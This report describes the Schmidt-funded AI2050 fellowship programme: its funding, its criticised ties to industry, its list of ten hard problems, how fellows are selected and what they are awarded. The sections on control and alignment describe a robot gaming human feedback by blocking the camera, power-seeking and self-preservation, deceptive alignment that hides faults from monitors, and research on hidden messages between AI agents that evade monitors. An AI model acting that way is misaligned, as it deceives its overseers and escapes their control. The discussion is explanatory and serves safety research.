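# AI2050: the Schmidt Sciences fellowships for research on beneficial AI

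## What is AI2050, and who pays for it and runs it?

AI2050 is a philanthropic fellowship programme for research on artificial intelligence (AI). It pays researchers, most of them at universities, to work on problems that its founders believe must be solved for AI to have benefited society by 2050. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy Schmidt, fund the programme. Eric Schmidt co-chairs it with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

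AI2050 awards Senior Fellowships to established researchers and Early Career Fellowships to people in postdoctoral or pre-tenure posts. Schmidt Sciences, the Schmidts' science philanthropy, now runs the programme. It selects candidates by closed nomination, so researchers cannot apply and must be put forward by others. It holds a yearly meeting of the fellows and promises open publication of the work it supports. The fellows' disciplines range from computer science and economics to philosophy and religious studies, and AI safety is only one of their subjects.

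### The launch

The Schmidts launched AI2050 on 16 February 2022 through Schmidt Futures, their earlier philanthropic organisation. The Berggruen Institute's short biography *Eric E. Schmidt* dates Schmidt Futures to 2017. Schmidt Futures announced that the Schmidts were committing $125 million over five years, an average of $25 million a year until early 2027.

Manyika presented AI2050 as an answer to what the programme calls its motivating question: if it is 2050 and AI has proved "hugely beneficial to society", which problems did people solve, and which opportunities did they take, to bring this about? Planners call this method backcasting, which means assuming a good outcome and working back to its conditions. The resulting programme is broad. Research on controlling advanced AI systems qualifies because a failure to control them could rule out the good outcome, and research on drug discovery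 qualifies because new medicines would be part of that outcome. The motivating question doesn't provide a way to rank these two kinds of research.

Schmidt Futures named two publications behind the idea. One is *The Age of AI*, a book that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The other is an issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, on AI and society. Manyika, Schmidt's co-chair, edited the issue, which was still unpublished at the launch and due out in April. Schmidt Futures invited the issue's contributors to join an expert group for the programme, along with people who had helped draw up a list of "hard problems" for the fellows to work on.

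Manyika had also compiled the list, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO commits $125M to launch AI initiative*. In an email to Fox Business, he said the aim was to get the most out of AI while reducing its dangers, and that both depended on AI that was more capable and more general, as well as safe. His examples of things to get right included goal misspecification (giving a system an objective that differs from what its designers meant), "provably beneficial systems" and "human compatibility". The last two phrases are close to the vocabulary of Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley and was one of the first five fellows. Technical safety was therefore part of the programme from the start, as was the aim of making AI more capable, which some safety researchers regard as part of the problem.

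VentureBeat reported that Rediet Abebe, a Berkeley professor and supposedly one of the first recipients, said she had received no award and asked the programme to remove her from consideration. She is not among the five people on Schmidt Futures' list of the first fellows.

### Why the work was hard to fund

Schmidt Futures described the research it wanted as often multi-disciplinary and "typically hard to fund", but it did not say why. VentureBeat's explanation, in its coverage of the launch, was that companies had come to dominate AI research and little money was available for work outside them. It cited a paper which found that the share of AI research with corporate ties, through funding or an author's affiliation, doubled to 79% between 2008–09 and 2018–19. According to another study, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet hired 52 tenure-track AI professors between 2004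 and 2018.

This matters if companies choose different research questions from universities, and VentureBeat gave two reasons to think they do. First, experts had complained to *Wired* in 2020 that corporate laboratories focus on projects that require powerful data centres, so hardly anyone else can repeat the work. Second, commercial projects tended to give little weight to values such as justice and inclusion, and a company may not welcome research that reflects badly on its own products. VentureBeat's example was Timnit Gebru, a researcher it said Google fired in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru called the dismissal retaliation for a critical email, while Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told staff that the paper had not met the company's criteria for publication. The example is slightly awkward for AI2050 because its two co-chairs had made, or were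 making, their careers at Google.

The new money could not close the gap either. VentureBeat compared it with the at least $220 million that the US National Science Foundation was putting into eleven AI research institutes and the $1 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI alone, and called programmes like AI2050 "a start". AI2050 had $25 million a year to divide among many people, so it could hardly buy computing power on a company's scale. It could pay for researchers' time and for work on questions that companies had little reason to ask.

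The argument is sound for universities in general but weaker for the people AI2050 chose first. All five of the original fellows already directed a laboratory, centre or institute at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley or Oxford. Some of their projects may well have been hard to finance, but a general shortage of academic money is not evidence that they were. The argument is easier to make for younger researchers, whom the programme began to fund when Schmidt Futures (2022) announced fifteen Early Career Fellows that November.

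### From Schmidt Futures to Schmidt Sciences

In 2024 the Schmidts founded Schmidt Sciences, and AI2050 moved there from Schmidt Futures. That March, Schmidt Sciences (2024) said it had evolved from the core science work of Schmidt Futures over the previous five years, and named Stuart Feldman as its president and chief scientist. AI2050's funders, co-chairs, motivating question and $125 million commitment stayed the same.

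Schmidt Sciences lists its five centres as AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and science systems. AI2050 belongs to the first, within the AI and Advanced Computing Institute. A Schmidt Sciences job advertisement, *Senior Program Scientist, AI and Advanced Computing Institute*, divides the institute's work into strands and places AI2050 under "Science of AI", beside a programme named Science of Trustworthy AI. That strand is for understanding and controlling AI systems, managing the risks of advanced AI, and making AI more reliable where commercial interest is limited. A separate strand, "Beneficial AI", has programmes on the humanities and the labour market. This suggests that the institute places the fellowship closer to safety than the fellowship's motivating question would imply, though a heading in a job advertisement is weak evidence of priorities.

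Ryan Gajarawala, an associate at the institute, runs the fellowship from day to day, rather than either co-chair. He leads the programme's strategy, execution and selection, according to his staff profile, Schmidt Sciences' *Ryan Gajarawala*. In *Associate, AI2050*, Schmidt Sciences asked for two to four years of work experience and offered $120,000 to $160,000 a year. The associate manages the selection and review of both kinds of fellow, keeps in touch with the research teams, monitors the budget, and sets up ways of measuring the programme's effect. The associate reports to the institute's director, and the two assess candidates together before or during review by outside experts.

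Mark Greaves is the senior member of staff. In December 2024, Schmidt Sciences (2024) listed him as executive director of AI2050. By February 2026, Schmidt Sciences listed him as executive director of AI and advanced computing as a whole. The AI2050 website still listed him as executive director in July 2026, so the wider post seems to now include the narrower one. Greaves spent much of his earlier career in US government research. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Mark Greaves*, he directed programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and later led AI work in the National Security Directorate of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

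### The co-chairs' other interests

Schmidt was chairman and chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, and then its executive chairman and a technical adviser, according to the Broad Institute's *Eric E. Schmidt*. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government. In October 2021 he and his wife set up the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that makes recommendations on American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. The privacy group EPIC called the project a privatised version of the commission, and complained that the government was rolling out untested AI systems when it should have been building oversight and the ability to enforce civil rights law.

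Schmidt also invests in AI companies. Funds he owns or has a stake in had put money into at least 57 of them, according to PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, a digest of another outlet's report from the Biden years. Manyika was an unpaid senior adviser to Schmidt Futures from 2019 and was Google's head of technology and society when AI2050 began. The American Bazaar still described him as a Google senior vice president in November 2025.

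Complaints about the mixture of philanthropy, policy and investment reached the press in March 2022, a month after the launch, when Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of two people in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The money went through the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit, under a scheme that lets outside experts take temporary federal posts while a body outside government keeps paying them. The complaint was that the office worked on AI policy while Schmidt had a financial interest in AI. *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden’s Science and Technology Office*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of Politico's findings, adds that more than a dozen of the office's employees had been associates of Schmidt. At the time, he chaired the AI and quantum technology company Sandbox AQ and sat on the board of the defence company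 Rebellion Defense. The White House replied that its ties to him were not unusual.

Rachel Wallace, the office's former general counsel, filed a whistleblower complaint over the possible conflicts of interest, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. In December 2022, The Washington Times (2022) found at least six of the federation's fellows in another federal office, which advises agencies across the executive branch. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the White House office to request its communications with the federation and details of the staff whose salaries the federation funded.

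The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, has criticized Schmidt's investments most forcefully. It argues that he has called for government spending that could go to companies he has a share in. The group's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* also points to a $17 million investment that his private foundation made in 2019, while he was chairing the national commission and publicly warning about China's use of AI.

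These complaints are about salaries inside government, public advice and private holdings, not about AI2050, which pays researchers, nearly all of them academics, for work that they then publish. But the programme's two chairmen have close ties to the AI industry, one of them compiled the list of problems that guides the awards, and researchers need someone else to nominate them. Researchers who want an award might therefore hesitate to criticise Google. That is a reason to look at whom the programme has chosen and what they have written, but an overlap of interests does not show that anyone has steered a grant.

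### Schmidt's public case for the programme

Schmidt has given a statement with most of the programme's announcements, and their emphasis has varied. In February 2022 he focused on harm, saying that nobody in the early days of the internet and social media had expected the platforms to disrupt elections. The lesson, he said, was to prepare for the "unintended consequences" of AI while there was time. In November of that year he asked for attention to both the benefits and the risks. Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, reported that despite his concern about risk, he preferred agreement among the companies to early regulation.

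By March 2024 he was speaking of safety, reliability and benefits together, and in December he said that the benefits of AI "can far outweigh the challenges", provided that people acted thoughtfully. The following summer, Fortune (2025) described him as a big part of bringing Silicon Valley and Washington together, at an AI exhibition that treated business, geopolitics and national defence as connected. His November 2025 statement barely mentioned risk. The University of Oxford's *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* quotes him as saying, "AI is underhyped, especially when it comes to its potential to benefit humanity."

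In July 2026, Eric Schmidt joined more than 200 economists and technology leaders in warning that AI could reshape the global economy, according to *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI* (Sunil, 2026). He expressed the same concern in October, when he said the direction AI takes will depend on researchers willing to "confront risks before they become crises", according to the University of Toronto's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*.

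It is unclear how much to infer from these statements. They are a few sentences each, written for press releases, and are a poor guide to what the programme funds. The cohort that Schmidt introduced by calling AI underhyped included Christian Schroeder de Witt at Oxford, who studies how AI agents might exchange hidden messages or carry out attacks that no monitor can detect. The 2026 cohort, which was announced with talk of crises, included Maddison's project on finding new medicines. AI2050 last revised the hard problems list, which is supposed to guide the awards, in June 2023, before the later statements.

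## What are the ten hard problems, and where does safety stand among them?

AI2050 lists ten hard problems in four groups, and three of the ten are mainly about safety. Problem 2 covers the failings of current AI systems, problem 3 covers the control of much more capable ones, and problem 8 covers misuse of AI and rivalry between companies and countries.

In *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, Manyika says he drew on earlier research, initiatives he and Schmidt had taken part in, and conversations with people who build AI or study its effects on society. Much of the list also appears in *Getting AI Right* (Manyika, 2022), his introduction to the *Daedalus* issue. There he separated AI's shortcomings, such as biased or false output (problem 2), from the things it could not yet do (problem 1).

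Schmidt Futures published the first version of the list on launch day and promised to update it often. At the end of August 2026, the list's web page still showed the June 2023 version.

In the list, "solve" can mean a full solution, but also "dramatic advances", or enough progress to stay "significantly ahead" of the difficulties as AI and its uses change. The last meaning matters most for safety, because a method that controls this year's systems may fail on next year's. Manyika doesn't say how far ahead researchers need to be.

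### The four groups

The first group, problems 1 to 3, concerns capabilities. Problem 1 is to overcome the scientific limits of present AI and make it more powerful, up to and including artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as humans at any kind of problem. Manyika's examples include causal reasoning and the ability to form new scientific theories. Problem 2 is to make AI systems safe, secure and reliable, especially where a failure could do serious harm. Its examples include bias and inaccuracy. Problem 3 is to keep increasingly capable systems, and eventually AGI, under control and compatible with people. Its examples include systems that rewrite themselves.

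Problems 4 to 6 concern AI's impact. Problem 4 is to have AI make a major contribution to solving at least one of humanity's greatest challenges, such as disease or climate change. Problem 5 covers AI's economic effects, including the future of work and the ownership of creative content, with particular attention to people and countries that do not lead in AI. Problem 6 concerns who develops AI and who benefits from it, including whether researchers outside the leading countries can get the resources they need.

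Under responsibility, problem 7 is to do research and use AI responsibly in different cultures and settings. One of its questions is when developers should release their models and tools openly. Problem 8 concerns misuse, competition and cooperation between countries, companies and others. Its examples include autonomous weapons and treaties on AI.

The last group is about how society and AI change together. Problem 9 is to adapt institutions, including regulation and education, quickly enough to keep up with AI. Problem 10 is to work out what it means to be human in the age of AI. Manyika quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who expected that people freed from economic need would face the harder question of how to live well. Manyika's own examples include finding purpose in a world without economic striving.

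Manyika seems to see safety as part of developing AI, since he puts problems 2 and 3 under the heading of developing "more capable and more general AI", as qualities that such AI should have. The ten problems do not include whether anyone should build AGI at all, though problem 8 includes governing its arrival.

### Failures of present systems

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), a literature review, is the most detailed study of the list. It is not independent of AI2050, because a Schmidt fund helped to pay for it and Simson Garfinkel was AI2050's programme scientist from August 2022 to August 2023. Most of the other authors worked at Arb Research, a consultancy. The review describes what makes each problem hard and what research it needs, based mainly on work published between 2017 and 2022. Apart from some later additions,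 its coverage stops in January 2023.

They also used software to group the topics of workshops at five AI conferences, partly to test whether the ten problems were a natural way to divide the field. They called the result weak evidence, because the workshops were mostly technical and hardly covered the social problems.

Leech and colleagues take problem 2 to be about a system's worst performance, and problem 1 to be about its average or best. A system that is usually right can still be unfit to drive a car. They judged that most advanced models fell far below the reliability engineers normally expect, and that nobody understood the models well enough to detect and prevent dangerous behaviour.

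The usual engineering remedy is redundancy, which helps less here. In their example, a car has two stop-sign detectors, each of which misses one sign in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would miss only one sign in a million (0.001 × 0.001). But neural networks tend to fail on the same inputs, even when they differ in design and training data, so the real gain is much smaller.

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, would offer a stronger guarantee. But at the time of the review, the best methods could handle networks of up to about 100,000 neurons, while leading models had billions of adjustable parameters. It is also hard to write "safe" as a specification. The review concluded that any solution to problem 2 would need strict tests of how systems behave in real use, since developers can easily game the usual benchmarks.

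### Control and alignment of more capable AI

Problem 3 is about capable systems that pursue the wrong goal. The best-known cause is goal misspecification, or a badly chosen objective. In 2017 OpenAI used human feedback to train a robot to grasp a ball. Its judges watched through one fixed camera, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping but was easier. Leech and colleagues compare this with British hospitals that had to see emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and left them waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock would not start. Designers can add the missing conditions to an objective, but human preferences are so numerous and context-dependent that the additions might never end.

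Manyika also lists goal "drift" and "corruption", presumably meaning that an objective changes after the designers have set it. Leech and colleagues discuss the related danger that a system develops goals nobody gave it. Resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any purpose, so a capable planner may seek them whatever its original task. They cite a theorem that, under fairly general conditions, the best strategies for a system that learns from rewards tend to gain power over its surroundings. The theorem is about ideal strategies and does not show that trained systems will behave this way. Leech and colleagues say that power-seeking was uncommon when they wrote, because most systems could not plan far enough ahead.

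The paper's main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a system learns to recognise when people are monitoring it and hides its faults. This leads to its main criticism of the standard training method, in which people reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The method favours systems that look safe to the judges, whether or not they are. Harsher penalties could make this worse by favouring systems that deceive more patiently. The paper describes some proposals, such as having AI do part of the alignment research or using a second AI to interpret what the first one knows, but presents none of them as a solution.

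Stuart Russell proposes building the "provably beneficial systems" on the list by having a machine start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. An uncertain machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people correct it. Russell hopes to prove mathematically that such a machine benefits people under certain assumptions. Leech and colleagues quote him as saying that "we are a long way" from such a proof for really intelligent machines in the real world.

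Even a successful proof would leave what Manyika calls "normativity and plasticity" unresolved. Normativity is the question of which values a machine should follow. In the *Daedalus* issue, the philosopher John Tasioulas argued that designing AI to satisfy human preferences does not settle what those preferences ought to be. Plasticity means that preferences change, and a machine that learns what people want might also change what they want. Leech and colleagues avoid part of this problem by aiming only for intent alignment, which requires a system to try to do what its user intends. That aim is easier to agree on, but it does not protect against a user who intends harm.

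### Misuse, races and treaties

Problem 8 covers harmful users, as well as governments and companies that compete too hard to be careful. One of its examples is a race in which developers neglect safety to be first. No company can easily stop such a race alone, because one that slows down may lose its place. This is why Manyika lists verifiable treaties, under which each side can check that the others are keeping their promises. Schmidt had argued for something similar in the *Daedalus* issue. According to Manyika, he wanted even rival countries to explore shared limits on AI and, failing that, smaller measures to build trust.

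Leech and colleagues are not very hopeful about treaties. They found that leading countries had shown little interest in regulating military AI. They also reject the common comparison with an arms race, because most AI is not military and, unlike weapons, it makes an economy more productive. Treaties helped limit nuclear weapons, but AI earns money in ways that nuclear technology never did, so a country that holds back gives up economic gains as well as military strength.

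The review reproduces an assessment by researchers at IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. They expected AI to make relations between states less stable when used in weapons, cyberattacks or information warfare, but more stable when used in military intelligence and surveillance, presumably because each side would know more about the other. The review suggests few remedies beyond translation and monitoring tools that might improve the flow of information.

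### Should one programme fund both capabilities and safety?

Problem 1 calls for breakthroughs that lead towards AGI, and problem 3 calls for ways to make AGI safe. Under Manyika's definition of "solve", safety research has to stay ahead of what AI can do, so progress on problem 1 can undo progress on problem 3.

Manyika's case for pursuing both is conditional. He told the American Academy of Arts & Sciences (2022) that AI was worth pursuing for its benefits, provided that "several aspects" went right. In his *Daedalus* essay he wrote that many leading researchers wanted to prepare for AGI and to take safety into account while developing it. The two kinds of research also overlap. Leech and colleagues describe alignment as partly a matter of getting systems to apply goals learned in training to new situations, and problem 1 also aims to improve generalisation. They add that work on aligning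 current systems probably gives researchers the best feedback they will get for aligning stronger ones.

The same authors nevertheless argue against funding more capabilities research. An entire industry and a large academic field already work on problem 1, so an extra grant is likely to achieve less there than on the neglected problems. They also argue that faster progress leaves society less time to prepare. *Ten Hard Problems*, a summary by Garfinkel, Leech and colleagues on Leech's website, calls problems 1 and 4 "the accelerator pedal" and describes the other eight as comparatively short of money and staff.

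These two objections conflict, because a grant that adds little to capabilities can't take away much time either. The review put worldwide spending on AI research and development at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and AI2050's average of $25 million is about a hundredth of one per cent of that. But money is a poor measure of an idea's effect. The review's history of deep learning credits much of the progress to small technical tricks, which anyone could copy once they were published. A cheap academic project could therefore speed up the whole field, though few will.

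The argument about neglect does not depend on this. It gives a funder who cares about safety a good reason to leave most of problem 1 to companies and to support capabilities research mainly where it also makes systems more reliable. Manyika is in an awkward position to draw that conclusion. He oversees Google Research and reports to Google's chief executive, according to Schmidt Sciences' *James Manyika*, and Google DeepMind is one of the labs trying to build AGI.

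### Are the problems "wicked"?

Rittel and Webber coined the term "wicked" problem for a social problem that by its nature has no final solution. People disagree about values as well as facts, can't clearly tell when the work is finished, and can't safely learn by trial and error. Garfinkel, who wrote this part of the review, argues that the ten problems are not wicked if researchers state them precisely and realistically enough. Garfinkel finds this easiest to defend for problems 1 and 4, because people can test whether a new system does what earlier ones could not.

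He concedes that problems 3 and 6 to 9 are closer to being wicked, since any solution has to fit somebody's values. For example, a democrat would see a tool that helps informed voters control their government as progress, while a dictator would see it as a setback. This group includes two of the three safety problems, 3 and 8. The list's definition of "solve" adds to the difficulty, because the work of staying ahead of a changing technology never ends. The review's optimism is better founded for capabilities than for alignment or international cooperation.

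### How the list compares with AI in 2026

The list's expectations about what AI might become able to do have held up well. Problem 1 includes new scientific conjectures and theories, and problem 4 includes mathematics. In early 2023, the review's main example of AI discovering an algorithm was a faster way to multiply matrices that worked only in a very limited domain. On 21 May 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-assisted breakthrough on the planar unit distance problem, Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Another project resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, according to MICDE (2026), a computational science institute at the University of Michigan.

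Manyika also anticipated that AI would play a part in its own development, which he first presented as a danger. The June 2023 text lists "self-improving/self-rewriting systems" among the risks in problem 3. The review found only early signs of this, such as software that suggested 3% of new code at Google, and AI has since gone far beyond that. Manyika had become more positive by 2024, when he condensed the ten problems to five for an essay in the collection *The Digitalist Papers*. The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2024) reports that the essay includes "human-directed self-improvement" among the signs of success.

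This essay is the nearest thing to a newer version of the list, though AI2050 has not replaced the 2023 text with it. It combines capability with the safety of present systems in one problem and keeps alignment as another. It also gives markers of progress for each problem, which the original lacks. Several of them concern dangers that the 2023 text does not name:

- deception and manipulation by capable AI systems
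- the use of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- testing for likely new abilities before AI systems acquire them
- monitoring, the reporting of incidents, and agreed plans for the arrival of superintelligence.

These gaps matter more now that people let AI agents write software and act on the web for them. They needn't keep anyone from an award, since problem 3 covers "catastrophic risks" and control in general, so a project on deception would fit easily. But a list from 2023 does little to help decide which of the many eligible projects is most urgent. Schmidt Sciences has taken up some of the newer subjects elsewhere. Its slides describe its Trustworthy AI programme as one for testing the safety of systems built on large language models, and list interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, among the subjects it is exploring in 2026.

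## How are fellows chosen, what do they receive, and who are they?

Five rounds of closed nomination, from 2022 to 2026, have produced 127 fellows: 30 Senior Fellows and 97 Early Career Fellows.

### Selection

Both kinds of fellowship fund a specific project, often an ambitious one that crosses disciplines, according to Schmidt Sciences' directory, *Fellows Community*. Early Career Fellows are supposed to hold postdoctoral or pre-tenure posts, but AI2050 applies this rule loosely. Dan Hendrycks, a 2023 Early Career Fellow, runs the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Gleave, who joined in 2025, runs FAR.AI, both of which are non-profits rather than universities.

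AI2050 generally reserves five senior and 15 early-career awards a year, and gives more when it considers the pool extraordinary. It has given more than 15 early-career awards every year since the first, so about 20 is now normal.

Nominees evidently have to write a proposal, because the job advertisement for the associate who runs the programme mentions assessing "candidates and proposals". Besides that assessment and the outside review, the associate and the institute's director carry out "diligence", presumably checks on the people and their plans. The advertisement also mentions a review committee, but its stated task is to consider new directions for the programme, so it may have no say over individual fellows.

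Schmidt Sciences does not disclose who the nominators and reviewers are, or how many people they consider. Outsiders therefore can't work out a success rate, judge whether a candidate pool was extraordinary, or tell whether the nominators are mainly past fellows, university heads or people in the AI industry.

### Closed nomination or an open call?

Closed nomination saves work, because in an open competition most applicants write proposals that are rejected, and someone has to read them all. This helps AI2050, which has a small staff and fewer than 30 places a year. Nominators can also suggest people who would not think of applying to an AI programme, perhaps including Stephanie Dinkins, an artist at Stony Brook University, and Kelly Chibale, a chemist at the University of Cape Town.

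Relying on nominators disadvantages good researchers whom no nominator knows. This matters more for people a few years out of a doctorate, who depend more on a well-connected supervisor or department, than for senior researchers, whose work is widely read. If nominators mostly suggest people from places they know, the awards will tend to go to the same universities repeatedly.

The list of fellows is consistent with this worry. Of the 99 people in the first four cohorts, 33 now work at four universities: 12 at MIT, nine at Stanford, and six each at Berkeley and Toronto. At the end of 2024, Schmidt Sciences counted 37 institutions among its fellows. A year later, after 28 more fellows had joined, the number had risen only to 42, according to the University of Cambridge. *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) reports that five of the 28 fellows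 in the 2026 cohort are at MIT.

But these universities employ many of the leading researchers in AI and would probably do well in an open competition too. Separating the effect of closed nomination from that of talent would require knowing whom AI2050 turned down. AI2050 could publish the number of nominees from each institution, without names, and still keep the process closed.

Schmidt Sciences already holds open competitions in a neighbouring field. In March 2026 it invited proposals for its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, with some grants worth more than $5 million (Cummings, 2026, *Schmidt Sciences Opens $1M+ Grants for Trustworthy AI Research*). A safety researcher without a nominator can therefore still seek money from the same funder, and possibly more of it. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists Maksym Andriushchenko, who leads a research group in Tübingen, under the Trustworthy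 AI programme, and he also became an AI2050 fellow in 2026. But the open call was for technical research, not policy analysis, so it was little help to economists, philosophers and political scientists, whom AI2050 also supports.

### What a fellow receives

Early Career Fellows in the first two cohorts could each receive up to $300,000 over two years, but the budgets were slightly too small for everyone to get the maximum. Schmidt Futures' *Fifteen Early Career Fellows Selected to Solve Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a total of up to $4 million for the first cohort, but fifteen full awards would have cost $4.5 million. Schmidt Sciences allocated up to $5.5 million for the nineteen fellows in the next cohort, whose full awards would have cost $5.7 million.

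Senior Fellows receive much more. The seven selected in 2023 shared up to $7 million, an average of up to $1 million each, according to Schmidt Futures' *Seven New Senior Fellows Selected to Solve Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence*. That still seems to be the usual amount. The philosopher David Danks, a 2026 Senior Fellow, is receiving $1 million over three years, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*.

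The 2024 awards lasted two years for both kinds of fellow, and awards since 2025 have lasted three. The 2026 cohort can receive up to $16 million in all. If each of its six Senior Fellows gets $1 million, as Danks does, $10 million is left for 22 Early Career Fellows, or about $455,000 each, though this is an estimate and not a published figure. That is about $152,000 a year, almost the same as the $150,000 a year that the first fellows could receive, before adjusting for inflation.

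Across the programme, average yearly funding per fellow fell from at most $240,000 for the 2024 cohort ($12 million divided among 25 people over two years) to about $190,000 for the 2026 cohort ($16 million among 28 people over three years). The share of senior fellows does not explain the drop, because it was about a fifth in both cohorts. A longer award may still be more useful to a new professor, who can promise a doctoral student or postdoc three years of work instead of two.

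*Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) reports that, besides the yearly meeting, fellows may get additional money for computing and for projects with other fellows. Programme staff can also decide that a project needs more support. The extra money could matter a good deal to some fellows, since a large experiment on a modern AI model can use up much of a small grant.

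The table below lists each cohort's size, its announced funding and a few of its members. The 2023 cohort was announced in two parts, with the Early Career Fellows named in March 2024.

| Cohort | Senior Fellows | Early Career Fellows | Money announced | Some of the fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | Up to $4 million, for Early Career Fellows only | Erik Brynjolfsson (economics), John Tasioulas (philosophy), Jennifer Ngadiuba (particle physics) |
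| 2023 | 7 | 19 | Up to $7 million for Senior Fellows and $5.5 million for Early Career Fellows | Kelly Chibale (drug discovery), Stephanie Dinkins (art), Jeffrey Ding (political science) |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | Up to $12 million | David Autor (economics), Carla Gomes (computing for sustainability), Raphaël Millière (philosophy) |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | More than $18 million | Alán Aspuru-Guzik (chemistry), Shirley Ho (astrophysics), Natasha Jaques (computer science) |
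| 2026 | 6 | 22 | Up to $16 million | David Danks (philosophy), Sendhil Mullainathan (economics), Andrea Bajcsy (robotics) |

### How the awards compare with the $125 million

The announced awards total about $62.5 million, half of the $125 million the Schmidts committed for the five years to early 2027. This total excludes awards to the first five Senior Fellows. If they received $1 million each, as the 2023 Senior Fellows did, the total would be about $67.5 million, or 54% of the commitment.

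Most of these figures are upper limits. In 2025 Schmidt Sciences described the 28 fellows as "eligible" for more than $18 million, which the University of Cambridge restated as $18 million that they "will receive". Payments by early 2027 will also total less than the awards, because more than half of the $62.5 million is for the 2025 and 2026 cohorts, whose three-year awards run until about 2028 and 2029.

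However, the total counts only the basic awards. AI2050 also pays for staff, yearly gatherings, and additional grants for computing and joint projects. These would have to cost nearly as much as the fellowships to account for the whole difference. That seems like a lot for a programme that mainly makes awards, but the extra grants could be large, and a commitment may include money that the Schmidts have set aside but not yet given out.

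The announcements do not show whether the Schmidts have kept their promise, but they make clear that $125 million is a poor measure of what researchers have received so far. The awards, which have averaged about $12.5 million a year, are a better basis for comparing AI2050 with other funders. Because of the later awards, AI2050 will have fellows to support for some years after the original commitment ends, whether or not the Schmidts renew it.

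### Fields, employers and countries

By the end of 2024 the 71 fellows came from 15 academic disciplines. Many are computer scientists, but people from different fields sometimes work on the same question, such as what people can learn from an AI system that predicts well but can't explain how. Miles Cranmer at Cambridge starts from physics, where AI models sometimes make better predictions than the best theories. He develops ways to turn what a model has learned into a theory that scientists can read, and plans to apply them to large models trained on scientific data. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at MIT, also wants to turn patterns that AI can detect into theories that people can test. The philosopher Karina Vold studies the human side, including how people's limited ability to understand such discoveries should affect how they use AI to make them.

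Other fellows study AI's effects on institutions and on people's values. Juan Carlos Perdomo at New York University is working on how public bodies should use predictions to share out scarce help, such as tutoring for students or job training for the unemployed. His Schmidt Sciences page describes plans to try the results with government agencies. Danks is studying a feedback loop in which people shape AI systems around their values and the systems then change those values. This is close to what Manyika calls "plasticity" in his list. Tobias Rees, who heads the company Limn, is writing histories of concepts such as agency, truth and work to understand how AI alters them.

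Some fellows have posts at AI companies as well as universities. Roger Grosse, a Toronto professor and 2024 Senior Fellow, is on Anthropic's alignment team, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh works part-time at Google DeepMind, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, and Dan Hendrycks advises xAI and Scale AI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Dan Hendrycks*. Such posts can give researchers access to systems that no university could build, and some fellows may have taken them after their awards. But they weaken the picture of AI2050 as supporting research outside industry, because a fellowship pays for academic work without making the academic independent of the companies.

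The fellows are more varied in subject than in location. Judging by their present posts, 71 of the 99 fellows in the first four cohorts work in the United States, ten in the United Kingdom and eight in Canada. Switzerland and India have three each, Singapore has two, and Germany and South Africa have one each. Some have moved since their award. Millière, for example, was at Macquarie University in Australia and is now at Oxford. The count doesn't show where the fellows grew up.

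Chibale is the only one of the 99 who works in Africa, and none works in China or Latin America. This fits badly with problem 6 on the programme's list, giving people and countries outside AI development a part in it. Some fellows in rich countries may well work on that problem, but the money and the experience of running a project go mostly to universities that already have plenty of both.

The 2026 cohort is somewhat more European than the earlier ones. ELLIS, a network of AI researchers in Europe, lists six of its members among the 28 fellows, in four countries. One is Francis Bach at Inria, the French national institute for computing research. France had no fellows in the earlier cohorts. Three of the others work at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Antonio Orvieto, the only earlier fellow in Germany, also works. The programme may therefore add fellows in a country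 by returning to an institution where it has funded someone before.

The fellows are harder to divide among the ten hard problems, because the labels on their Schmidt Sciences profiles, such as "Capabilities", "Alignment" or "Great Opportunities", are only a rough guide to their work. Stuart Russell's profile is labelled "Capabilities", although his project aims at general-purpose AI that is provably safe and easier to control than present systems. Karina Vold's is labelled "Alignment", although her project is about human learning and discovery. A count of the "Alignment" labels would include Vold and miss Russell, one of the best-known safety researchers in the programme.

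## What have the fellows done on safety, and what difference has the programme made?

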